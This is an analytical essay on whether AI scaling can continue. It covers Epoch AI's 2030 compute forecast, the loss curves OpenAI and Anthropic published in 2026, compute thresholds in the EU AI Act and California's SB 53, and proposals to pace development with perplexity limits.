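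Ord's "scaling paradox" is the hardest of these arguments to dismiss because he accepts the scaling laws. He points out that the curves are impressively smooth but the returns are terrible, since halving the loss takes about a million times the compute. The usual reply is that anyone who had read the 2020 paper already expected this. Amodei spoke in 2024 of training runs growing from $100 million to $100 billion within a few years. At a constant price per operation, that thousandfold increase would cut the loss by only 29% under the 2020 law, but he thought it was worth the money.

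This answers the charge that scaling had broken down, but Ord's arithmetic is still right. The value of each small reduction in loss remains in dispute, and Ord's case on this point is incomplete because it assumes that training methods don't improve. If algorithmic efficiency rises three- to sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimated, a team gains the equivalent of ten times the compute every 15 to 25 months without buying more chips. Spending more on compute still brings poor returns, but companies can also lower loss by improving their algorithms.

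Some experts still held the pessimistic view two years after the first reports. Stanford's AI100 project asks a panel of experts to assess the field every five years. *Stanford AI100 report* (Constantin, 2026) describes the latest assessment, dated 10 November 2026, by a panel of 12 that included Hooker. The panel credits scaling with the main advances of the past five years, but thinks that good new data is running short and that frontier compute costs too much. It expects smarter algorithms, smaller models and longer reasoning to take over from scaling.

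Twelve days later OpenAI published its loss curve, which falls most steeply in 2026. If the panel meant that pretraining could bring little further improvement, that part of the report was already out of date, as the panel had jokingly warned it would be. The panel's emphasis on longer reasoning is better founded, since much of the gain from GPT-4o to o3 came from training the model to reason. A loss curve can't refute the panel's judgment that AI "is not yet paying its way", because that is a claim about revenue and productivity.

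### Gemini 3 and the "age of research"

Google gave the most direct reply of 2025 when it released Gemini 3 on 18 November. Oriol Vinyals, one of the Gemini project's leaders, credited improvements in both pretraining and post-training. He said that the jump in pretraining from Gemini 2.5 was as big as any the team had seen, and that he saw no wall ahead. Vinyals was answering Sutskever, whose NeurIPS talk had marked the tenth anniversary of a paper they wrote together.

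This was good evidence that pretraining could still produce large gains, since it came from the company whose previous Gemini had reportedly fallen short. It was weaker evidence that larger training runs produce such gains, because Google published neither a loss nor a compute figure, and "better pretraining" can mean cleaner data or a better architecture as easily as more chips. Vinyals was also promoting a new product.

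A week later Sutskever told the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel that the field was returning to an "age of research". He had told Reuters that the 2010s were the age of scaling, but he now dated it from 2020 to 2025. He doubted that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform what models could do, because they generalise far worse than people. His example was a coding model that introduces a second bug while fixing the first, then brings back the first when asked to fix the second.

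Many listeners again thought Sutskever was claiming that progress was about to stop. He posted a correction within days. Scaling current methods would keep bringing improvements and would not stall, he said, but something important would still be missing. His correction is compatible with everything Vinyals had said about Gemini 3.

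## Epoch AI's 2030 forecast: data, chips, power and money

Sutskever told NeurIPS in December 2024 that computing power would keep growing while the supply of text would not. Epoch AI had estimated both four months earlier in *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?*. The compute used in the largest training runs had been growing about fourfold a year. Epoch AI examined whether there would be enough electricity, chips and data for this to continue, and whether communication delays between chips would limit it. It concluded that a run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would be feasible by 2030. GPT-4 took roughly 2 × 10²⁵, so the increase would be about as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4. Epoch AI mostly did not address whether anyone would pay for such a run.

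### What the run would need

Epoch AI based its power estimate on the largest Llama 3 model, which Meta trained on 16,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Each chip needs about 1,700 watts, including cooling and networking, so the cluster needed 27 megawatts. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would take 5,000 times as much computation. But Epoch AI expected chips to do four times as much computation per watt by 2030, 8-bit arithmetic to double that figure again, and runs to last three times as long. Power would therefore rise only about 200-fold, to roughly 6 gigawatts. All American data centres together used about 20 gigawatts at the time.

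To see whether one company could get that much, Epoch AI projected that American data-centre capacity would grow from 40 to 90 gigawatts by 2030, with 60 going to uses other than AI. If the largest company held a third of the remaining 30 and used 80% of its share for a single run, it would have about 8 gigawatts across several sites. The 80% looks generous, because Epoch AI later estimated that training, experiments and serving users each take roughly a third of AI power demand. On that split, the run would get about 3 gigawatts, or nearly 7 if the company paused its experiments, as Google partly did for a large run in 2024.

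The run would also need almost 20 million H100s or their equivalent in newer chips. The bottlenecks in 2024 were fast memory and advanced packaging, the step that joins the memory to the processor. Epoch AI expected both to grow quickly enough for one company to have about 100 million H100 equivalents available for training by 2030.

Epoch AI estimated that the indexed web holds about 500 trillion tokens of deduplicated text, some 30 times as many as the largest training set known at the time. At Chinchilla's 20 tokens per parameter, that much text would suit a model with 25 trillion parameters. Training it would take 6 × 25 trillion × 500 trillion ≈ 7.5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, less than half the target. Epoch AI made up the difference with images and video. Its central guess was that one image or one second of video is worth 22 tokens of text.

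Communication delay matters because a model's updates have to happen one after another, and each takes at least as long as signals need to pass through every layer in turn. By the Chinchilla rule, 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would train a model with 41 trillion parameters on 820 trillion tokens. At 60 million tokens per update, the batch size GPT-4 reportedly reached, training would take about 14 million updates. A nine-month run would leave 1.7 seconds for each. Epoch AI put the delay on very large clusters at up to 440 microseconds a layer, so the model could have nearly 4,000 layers, compared with Chinchilla's 80, before delay became the limit.

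| Constraint | What Epoch AI expected by 2030 | Largest run it would allow (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one campus | 1 to 5 gigawatts | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across several sites | 2 to 45 gigawatts | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 20 to 400 million H100 equivalents for training | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data, including images and video | 400 trillion to 20,000 trillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
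| Communication delay | Up to nine months of training | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

Epoch AI expected power to run short first, then chips. Its estimate for data is the least certain, with a range of more than three orders of magnitude.

### How far away it is

The largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4 (released in July 2025), took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP according to Epoch AI. The target is 400 times larger. Epoch AI now estimates that frontier training compute has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of fourfold to sixfold. If compute grows by a factor g each year, a 400-fold increase takes ln(400)/ln(g) years.

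| Growth per year | Years needed | Reached, counting from Grok 4's release | Reached, if Grok 4 was still the largest run in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times | 3.7 | 2029 | 2030 |
| 4 times | 4.3 | 2029 | 2031 |
| 3 times | 5.5 | 2030 | 2032 |
| 2.5 times | 6.5 | 2032 | 2033 |
| 2 times | 8.6 | 2034 | 2035 |

The starting date matters because developers rarely disclose their training compute. Epoch AI's 2024 trend implied a training run of about 1.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP by December 2026, but nobody has announced one. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed that month that most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. In a reply on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), Vladimir Nesov notes that the company's largest models could have used more, since the disclosure covers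 only "most" models.

AI developers may therefore have chosen to slow the growth of single training runs while supplies of chips and power were still growing. Sam McCandlish of Anthropic said that much of the recent gain in capability came from better algorithms, and OpenAI probably used less compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5. This makes the size of the largest run a poorer measure of progress than it seemed in 2024, though it doesn't make the 2030 run less feasible.

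### Chips: on schedule so far

Epoch AI assumed in 2024 that makers would produce 30% to 100% more AI processors each year and that each year's processors would be 44% faster than the last, so the compute sold each year would grow 1.9- to 2.9-fold annually. Josh You reports in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that it has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. That is in the upper half of the range, though well below the roughly sixfold growth of 2023. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they aren't statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next chips.

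By the end of 2025, makers had sold AI chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The 2030 training run alone would need about that many, but the rapid rise in chip output makes this less daunting. Broadcom alone shipped the equivalent of 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, all in processors it makes for Google, according to Josh You's *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*.

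Epoch AI assumed that the best-supplied company could put about a quarter of all chips into one run, so its estimate of 100 million chips for one company implied a world total of roughly 400 million. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li found that world capacity grew 2.6-fold in the latest year measured. At that rate, the total would pass 400 million in early 2029. If it only doubled each year, it would do so in 2030.

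Training runs have been growing faster than the supply of chips. OpenAI and Anthropic sustained this growth by taking a larger share of the world's compute, which was still only 15% to 20% at the end of 2025. If their compute quadrupled each year while the world's tripled, their share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80% in five. After that, their compute could grow no faster than chip production, and the later dates in the table above, for growth of 2.5- to 3-fold, would be the realistic ones.

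Developers have also trained models for longer, which Epoch AI estimates accounts for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. Training runs can't keep lengthening for long, because a developer that trains one model for a year misses a year of better chips and methods. Epoch AI thinks compute growth could slow after 2027 as a result, unless companies add chips faster.

### Power: the sites and the grid

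The largest AI data centre in November 2026 was Amazon's site for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana. Its computing equipment can draw about 1,037 megawatts, more than the city of San Diego uses on average, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). xAI's Colossus 2 had 946 megawatts, and OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, had 824. The largest site under construction, Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin, should reach 2,263 megawatts in 2028. One campus has already reached the bottom of Epoch AI's range of 1 to 5 gigawatts, but no site on its list of the largest planned sites comes near 5 gigawatts. Two or three sites the size of Fairwater could supply 6 gigawatts.

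Computing capacity is growing faster than power because each generation of chips does more computation with the same electricity. According to Epoch AI, the computing capacity of the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown 3.3-fold a year. Meta's Hyperion site in Louisiana should have 3.7 million H100 equivalents at the start of 2028, less than a fifth of what the 2030 run would need. If the record kept growing at that pace, one site would have 20 million by mid-2029. This projection extrapolates from two years of data and goes well beyond the sites now under construction.

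Companies are more likely to join several sites. OpenAI already spread GPT-4.5's training over more than one cluster, and its Stargate programme had about 7 gigawatts of planned capacity by May 2026, according to Quartz (2026). In 2024 Epoch AI thought connecting the sites would be easier than powering them, because laying more fibre costs a small fraction of what the chips cost.

Building power stations is also affordable. Epoch AI calculated that by 2030 the equipment and fuel to power a cluster would cost about 40% as much as its chips. Delays are harder to solve with money. In the United States, new transmission lines take about ten years, new power stations have recently waited an average of five years for a grid connection, and transformers can take two years to arrive. Epoch AI thought developers could avoid some of these delays with gas plants, which can be built in under two years.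 But turbines have since become scarce. GE Vernova, one of the few companies that make large ones, said in December 2025 that its orders and reservations stretched into 2029. A company that had not reserved turbines by then would struggle to use new gas plants for a run in 2030, so power still looks like the tightest physical limit.

### Text: how much is left

*Will we run out of data?*, a 2024 Epoch AI paper by Villalobos and colleagues, estimated the usable stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. This is lower than the 500 trillion on the indexed web mainly because much web text is poor. If training sets kept growing at the same pace, developers would use the whole stock between 2026 and 2032, or earlier if they over-trained their models as Meta did with Llama. Alibaba trained Qwen3 on 36 trillion tokens in 2025, about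 an eighth of the central estimate, so the stock was not close to running out then. Good text on particular subjects can run short much sooner, which may be what OpenAI's team meant when it said that data had become the limit for parts of GPT-4.5's training.

Developers can also use the same text more than once. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues trained about 400 models, with up to 9 billion parameters, on repeated text. They found that a developer who has U unique tokens and repeats them R times after the first pass gets the same benefit as from

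D′ = U × [1 + 15.4 × (1 − e^(−R/15.4))]

fresh tokens. Four passes are worth 3.7 passes over new text, so they cost almost nothing in quality. Sixteen passes are worth only 10.6, and 40 are worth 15.2. However many times the developer repeats the text, the benefit never exceeds about 16 times the original.

If careful filtering leaves 100 trillion good tokens out of the web's 500 trillion, this formula implies that the 2030 run would need about 11 passes over them to match 820 trillion unique tokens. The developer would process some 1,070 trillion tokens and waste nearly a quarter of the compute. This would add to the cost of the run but wouldn't stop it. The estimate is somewhat optimistic, because Muennighoff and colleagues found that extra parameters also lose value when text is scarce. Nobody has tested the formula at anything like this scale, either. On the other hand, reinforcement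 learning would take a share of the compute, and if it took half, pretraining would need only about 580 trillion tokens.

In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), Kim, Kotha and colleagues at Stanford studied how much a model could learn from a fixed amount of text with unlimited compute. They trained models on only 200 million tokens, passing over them many times. Ordinary settings soon led to overfitting. The best remedy was to raise weight decay, which shrinks the parameters slightly at each update, to about 30 times its usual strength. Averaging the predictions of several independently trained models lowered the loss further. They estimated that the two techniques together could match the standard method with about a fifth of the text. Training one smaller model to imitate the group kept 83% of the benefit of averaging, so users wouldn't have to run all of them.

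A fivefold saving would largely remove the shortage of text if it held at scale. But 200 million tokens is 75,000 times less than Meta used for its large Llama 3 model. The claim that the saving persists with more data relies on another extrapolated scaling law. The method also replaces text with compute, so it helps only companies with compute to spare.

### Text written by models

Synthetic text could remove the data limit altogether, but it would require more compute. Epoch AI argues that checking an answer is often easier than producing one, so developers can use the automatic tests already used in reinforcement learning and keep only the solutions that pass as training text. A model can also produce better text by reasoning at length first. Epoch AI had previously found that step-by-step reasoning took about ten times the inference compute and improved answers as much as a tenfold increase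 in training compute. If the same were true for training text, a model could write text good enough to train a successor with ten times its training compute. Generating that text would take about as much compute as training the successor, so the total would double.

Doubling a run's compute to use artificial text is tolerable, since it delays the run by six months when compute grows fourfold a year. Epoch AI nevertheless left artificial text out of its forecast because nobody had shown that it worked for pretraining frontier models.

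Later experiments suggest that artificial text works better as a supplement to human text than as a replacement for it, at least for general knowledge. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025), Kang and colleagues trained more than 1,000 models on different mixtures. With larger data budgets, models trained on one-third web pages rephrased by a model and two-thirds ordinary web text reached the same loss five to ten times faster than models trained on ordinary web text alone. Training only on rephrased text was no faster than training on ordinary text, and training only on artificial textbooks gave a higher loss on many kinds of writing.

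The best-known objection to training on artificial text is model collapse. Shumailov and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2024 that when each model learns from the output of the one before, rare facts and phrasings disappear and later models degrade. Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied that year that collapse happens when artificial text replaces the original data, and that models stay stable when developers add it to the original data. Developers have no reason to throw away their human text, so collapse is a smaller worry than imperfect checking. If the grader can't recognise a subtle error, more compute produces more text with the same error. This is a bigger problem in history and medicine, which mostly lack the reliable graders that mathematics and code have.

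### Who pays

In its 2025 follow-up, *AI in 2030*, Epoch AI still thought growth could continue to the end of the decade. It listed a change in investors' mood, regulation, and shortages of chips or energy among the most likely reasons for a slowdown.

Investors have so far been willing to fund the build-out. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft made $413 billion in capital investments in 2025, up from $224 billion in 2024. By late October 2026, those four and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion in future spending, according to a Bloomberg count reported in The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out*. The total includes leases of up to 30 years and some items unrelated to AI, so it isn't comparable with a single year's investment.

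This spending has outgrown the companies' own cash. In June, Epoch AI projected that the five companies' combined capital spending would overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026 (*AI data centers*). By October, Alphabet and Meta both had negative free cash flow. In November, the Bank of England warned that borrowing for AI was adding to risks in the financial system (Reuters, *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*, 2026). The Bank called the financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". Financing is circular when, for example, a chip maker invests in a company that uses the money to buy the chip maker's products. Trouble at one firm can then spread quickly to its suppliers and lenders.

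Investors who support the spending point to demand. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes estimates that the number of tokens the world's chips can serve is growing three- to fourfold a year, while demand is growing about tenfold. The price of renting a chip for an hour rose by about 30% in early 2026, which would be unlikely if there were a glut of chips. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter and was reportedly near $45 billion by May. The world pays about $60 trillion a year for labour, so AI wouldn't have to replace much of it to justify trillions of dollars of investment.

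Doubters reply that the size of the economy will limit growth at this pace. AI investment is already approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of world output. Once the leading developers can no longer take compute from everyone else, fourfold growth would require this investment to more than double every year, even with cheaper chips. Epoch AI thinks that would be possible only if AI dramatically accelerated economic growth. *Slowdown After 2028* is more pessimistic, arguing that training compute will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029, just as natural text runs out, and that reasoning training may mostly bring out abilities the base model already has. Matching the scaling of the six years or so after ChatGPT could then take 20 to 25 years.

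The calculation of a slowdown is sound, but it predicts a long delay because it assumes that algorithms contribute little. The best models improved faster after developers adopted reasoning training, and Anthropic advanced the frontier in 2026 with training runs smaller than Grok 4's. If investment merely stopped growing, existing chips would keep working and each year's purchases would add to them.

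The cost of compute gives a rough estimate of the revenue needed for the next tenfold steps in training compute. Suppose a company trains a model with 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, ten times Grok 4's compute, using 8-bit arithmetic at 40% of an H100's top speed. That takes about 1.7 billion chip-hours, or $3.5 billion at $2 an hour. If the final run uses a tenth of research and development compute, as at OpenAI in 2024, and research and development uses two-thirds of all compute, the company's total compute bill is about $52 billion a year. The table assumes that each further tenfold step takes two years and that chips become 30% more cost-effective each year.

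| Training run (FLOP) | Cost of the final run | Company's compute bill for the year |
|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10²⁷, at 2026 prices | $3.5 billion | $52 billion |
| 5 × 10²⁸, two years later | $21 billion | $310 billion |
| 2 × 10²⁹, about 14 months after that | $60 billion | $900 billion |

OpenAI's compute budget of about $50 billion for 2026 would nearly cover the top row, and Anthropic was spending at an annual rate close to $40 billion by the third quarter. Another tenfold step would require about $310 billion a year. To pay that out of revenue by the end of 2028, Anthropic would have to increase its sales about 2.1-fold a year from their May 2026 level, and would have nothing left for salaries or profit. That is far slower than its recent growth, and slower than the 3.4-fold a year that Epoch AI measured for OpenAI, so it is not unreasonable for investors to fund the spending in advance.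 But growth rates usually fall as companies get bigger, and lenders would risk large losses if Anthropic's fell below twofold a year.

The $900 billion compute bill in the last row, however, is larger than any company's total sales in 2025 and about as much as the whole industry's investment in AI in 2026. A company could cut the bill to about $300 billion by putting 30% of its research and development compute into the final run instead of 10%, but that would leave far less for the experiments that make such a run worth doing.

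## The loss curves OpenAI and Anthropic published in 2026

Epoch AI's forecast covered how large a training run could be in 2030 but not how far loss would fall. Outsiders had little basis for predicting loss because the leading developers had published almost nothing about their losses since GPT-4. On 22 November 2026 Pachocki released the losses of 13 OpenAI models, going back to GPT-3.5. Sam Altman called this the most important thing the company had published in a while, according to Don't Worry About the Vase. Twelve days later Jared Kaplan, who had led the 2020 study of scaling laws and was now Anthropic's chief science officer, published Anthropic's curve.

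Both curves fall, and OpenAI's falls much faster in 2026 than before. Neither shows how much compute each model took.

### OpenAI's numbers

OpenAI measured the loss of its base models on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of training. The loss was about 0.99 nats per token for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a recent model that was producing new mathematics. These losses correspond to perplexities of 2.69, 2.48 and 2.14.

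All of these losses are well below the 1.8 nats that Besiroglu and colleagues estimated as the irreducible loss for DeepMind's text. They can be lower because code, with its many closing brackets and repeated names, is easier to predict than prose.

Pachocki thinks of loss as a measure of compression. A program that predicts text can also compress it by giving short codes to the tokens it assigns high probability. The average code length in bits is the loss divided by ln 2, so GPT-3.5 would need 1.43 bits per token and the recent model 1.10, a saving of 23%. He believes most other techniques in modern AI use the intelligence that comes from training this compressor, so progress on compression is the thing to track.

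Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted two straight lines to the losses, joined at a breakpoint in February 2026, and left out OpenAI's newest internal model. On this fit, loss fell by 0.022 nats a year before the breakpoint and by 0.156 a year after it, about seven times as fast. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR now puts the ratio between four and ten, depending on the fitting method.

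Progress was uneven during the slow period. At 0.022 nats a year, loss would have fallen by about 0.07 nats between late 2022 and February 2026, but the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 alone lowered it by 0.08. OpenAI's base models therefore improved sharply by early 2023, hardly changed for almost three years apart from GPT-4.5, and then improved sharply again. Over the full four years, loss fell by about 0.06 nats a year. The slopes of the fitted lines do differ by a factor of seven, but that ratio compares a very good year with an unusually bad stretch.

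### Loss over time and loss against compute

A scaling law relates loss to compute for a fixed training recipe. A chart of loss against release date also reflects changes in data, architecture and training methods, as well as when the company chose to launch each model. A steep fall on such a chart could come from a much larger training run, a much better recipe at the same size, or some of each, so the chart neither confirms nor refutes a scaling law.

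OpenAI's version numbers allow a crude check. By the company's convention, GPT-4 used about ten times as much compute as GPT-3.5, and GPT-4.5 about ten times as much as GPT-4. The first increase lowered the loss by 0.08 nats, and the second by only 0.034, to about 0.876. Reaching 0.76 would require a further drop of 0.116. If each tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by 0.08 nats, that would take about 28 times GPT-4.5's compute, or roughly ten times the largest known training run. If each lowers it by 0.034, it would take about 2,600 times GPT-4.5's compute.

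Neither figure is plausible for a model trained in 2026. Unless the measurements are misleading, better data and methods must have produced much of the improvement. This check is rough because it relies on a naming convention instead of published compute figures, and some of the earlier gains also came from better training recipes.

### Could the break be an artefact?

Toby Ord suspects that it could, at least in part. One possible cause is OpenAI's change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the newer tokenizer splits the test code into 10% fewer tokens and OpenAI made no correction, GPT-3.5's loss in the newer tokens would be about 1.10 instead of 0.99. Loss would then have fallen by roughly 0.06 nats a year before February 2026, and the later rate would be about two and a half times as fast rather than seven times as fast. The tokenizer could account for much of the contrast between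 the two rates, but it changed in 2024, so it can't explain why loss fell so quickly in 2026.

Ord also objects to using code as the test text, because developers have put more emphasis on code in training, so newer models may have improved on it more than on anything else. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov examined 19 open-weight reasoning models, measuring the loss of their base models on code, web text and a miscellaneous collection, all newer than any of the models' training data. The three losses were strongly correlated, and using one instead of another hardly changed the relation between loss and capability. This somewhat supports using code as a test, though OpenAI may have changed its training mix more than the developers of those models did. OpenAI could settle the question by publishing its losses on ordinary prose.

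OpenAI acknowledges that the test set is small. A small sample may represent programming badly, but every model was tested on the same passages, so an unlucky selection is unlikely to produce a sudden break. The more serious risk is that newer training sets contain code that closely resembles the test code, even if they contain none of the test code itself.

### A backlog of research

The best-supported explanation for the timing is that OpenAI had fallen behind and caught up. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026, code-named Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. gw notes that this matches the bend in the curve. Spud and the base model behind GPT-6.2 seem to be about five or six months apart, and outsiders usually estimate that the largest runs take three or four months. OpenAI therefore had time to fix its pretraining problems and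 then train larger models with chips it already had.

The size of the fall is also consistent with two years of progress. Loss fell by roughly 0.14 nats between GPT-5.2 and the mathematics model, assuming GPT-5.2's loss was just below GPT-4's. At the four-year average of 0.06 nats a year, two years of progress would lower loss by 0.12 nats.

Unlike the alternatives, this explanation predicts that once a company has used up a backlog, its progress should slow to something like the earlier average. OpenAI's best base model would then have a loss near 0.70 in late 2027, compared with near 0.60 if the 2026 rate continued.

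Better data may have been a large part of the backlog. Patel and Han found that over six years, improvements in data helped more than improvements in model recipes, though only in tiny training runs. Raschka expects some future gains to come from dull work such as deciding how much code to include in the training data. Such changes would directly lower the loss on OpenAI's test.

### AI that speeds up AI research

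A more consequential possibility is that AI systems now do enough of the research to make each new model arrive sooner. The most direct evidence comes from METR's study of Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, compute, headcount and AI use.

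METR found that scores on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave ratios between 1.1 and 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration. METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI, but called that estimate substantially uncertain and thought other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025.

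That last qualification matters for OpenAI's curve because the research behind a base model released in February or March 2026 took place mainly in 2025 or earlier, when AI could do much less of it. Anthropic reports that Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the company's code before February 2025 and more than 80% by May 2026. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes Anthropic as saying that the gains it could identify in Claude Mythos Preview, from spring 2026, were "confidently attributable to human research, not AI assistance". AI assistance is therefore a weak explanation for the start of the break and a better one for models trained later in the year.

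It may not even be the right explanation at Anthropic. The LessWrong writer nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that each company sped up only once. OpenAI's capability scores began rising about twice as fast in 2024, around the introduction of reasoning models, and Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. On this reading, Anthropic's acceleration could be the effect of large-scale reinforcement learning, which reached Anthropic a year or more after OpenAI. METR had access to internal evidence that nostalgebraist lacks, but because of Anthropic's redactions, outsiders can't judge how well that evidence answers the objection.

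Lorica reports that Pachocki thinks another burst of advances in training algorithms could come as early as 2027, with AI helping to discover them.

### Why test scores show no matching break

METR found no break in the trend of test scores in February 2026, either in Epoch AI's index or in its own, the METR Capability Index. One might expect a break if base models began improving several times faster that month.

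On 5 December three METR researchers, Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich, published a possible reason, which Techkoll summarises. They think models differ both in how well they predict text and in how well they use additional output tokens. A model that uses long reasoning better can score higher even when its base loss barely changes. Both indexes allow models to write at length, so both abilities raise the scores. OpenAI's models have relied on the two abilities in different proportions over time.

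The order of events fits this explanation. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90% acceleration in its index to April 2024, in the middle of the period when OpenAI's loss was flat. Reasoning training could have driven the gains in scores then, and better base models could have accounted for part of them in 2026. But gains from the use of output tokens would have had to slow just as the base models improved for the overall trend to show no break. The METR researchers offer the idea as a hypothesis, in a format that METR reviews less thoroughly than its reports. Test scores may also lag behind improvements in a base model, because developers need time to adapt their reinforcement learning to the new model.

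### Anthropic's curve and Kaplan's reply

In his reply to Pachocki, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but gives reasons not to rely on it alone. Anthropic measured its curve on its own code, so only the slopes of the two companies' curves can be compared, according to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026). METR thinks Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, but that the change is less clear than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling during the years when OpenAI's was flat. That would be expected if the break in OpenAI's curve came largely from clearing a backlog that Anthropic didn't have.

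The comparison of OpenAI's models is the most useful part of Kaplan's case. The scores are on AECI.

| Model | Pretraining loss (nats) | Perplexity | Capability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 2.47 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 2.47 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 2.46 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 2.40 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four but scores 12 points lower than o3. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 had nearly equal losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. The differences came mainly from post-training, which a base model's loss does not reflect.

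Loss still matters. GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4o by ten points without training in long reasoning, and a lower loss probably makes later reinforcement learning more productive. But the losses alone are a poor guide to how the four models in the table rank.

Kaplan also wrote that most of Anthropic's capability gains in recent years had come from algorithmic progress, and that public estimates of Claude models' training compute had typically been too high. Most of the 2026 models were trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP. He still described compute as "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

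These statements are consistent because developers use most of their research compute on experiments rather than final runs. "Algorithmic progress dominated" therefore does not mean that a company with few chips could have made the same progress.

### What this does to compute thresholds in law

Several laws use training compute to decide which models need special oversight. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must then test the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the model against theft. California's SB 53, signed in 2025, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, counting both pretraining and later training such as reinforcement learning.

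Lawmakers chose compute partly because developers can calculate it before training starts, whereas they can measure loss and test scores only once they have a model. The scaling laws were the other reason, because they implied that a larger run would usually produce a more capable model.

Kaplan's disclosure weakens the California definition most. Some models that advanced the frontier in 2026 fell below its compute threshold, though Anthropic as a company would still be covered if it had trained any model above the threshold. The EU's lower threshold probably covers more of these models, but it won't indefinitely. If algorithmic efficiency rises three- to sixfold a year, a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today will take less than 10²⁵ within 15 to 25 months. Neither law counts the compute a model uses to think when it answers, so a developer can improve performance by using more of it without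 getting closer to either threshold.

The EU has partial remedies. The European Commission can designate a model below the compute threshold as a systemic risk on other grounds, or change the threshold, but lowering it would bring in smaller developers whose models are well behind the frontier. A law could instead use a company's total compute for research and development. That would cover a company such as Anthropic whatever the size of its latest training run, but it would do little to identify which of its models are dangerous.

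Compute is still a useful first filter, since anyone using 10²⁶ FLOP on one model is worth a regulator's attention. But low compute use is poor evidence that a model is harmless. A METR employee writing in a personal capacity, quoted by Don't Worry About the Vase, considered perplexity a much better basis for limits than compute alone, because so much of the recent acceleration seemed to come from using compute more efficiently.

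### Pachocki's proposal

Pachocki published the losses to propose that developers adopt "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements". Each company would commit not to exceed a limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reached a specified milestone. He accepted that the figures would help OpenAI's competitors, but thought shared safety measures were urgent enough to justify publishing them.

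A loss limit has a clear advantage over a compute limit. A developer that finds a method three times as efficient can train a much stronger model within its compute allowance, but the stronger base model would have a lower loss and would reach a loss limit. Pachocki acknowledged that companies' losses are hard to compare, that a loss figure doesn't correspond to any particular dangerous ability, that the measure misses progress outside pretraining, and that nobody knows how low loss can go.

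The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, considered a simple version of the idea, in which companies train no model with a lower perplexity for at least the next few months. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think a competent third party could solve the first difficulty by preparing a test set for every developer. They also don't see uncertainty about exactly which loss is dangerous as a serious problem, because they think there is already enough reason to slow down.

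They worry more that a company could game its loss. A model that never writes the letter Z could still be extremely capable, yet it would have infinite perplexity on any text containing a Z. A less extreme change would also work. Suppose one token in a hundred contains some rare feature, and a model gives each of those tokens a probability of one in three million instead of an ordinary one. Its loss on those tokens would rise to about 15 nats, and its average loss would rise by about 0.14, nearly as much as OpenAI's has improved since GPT-4.

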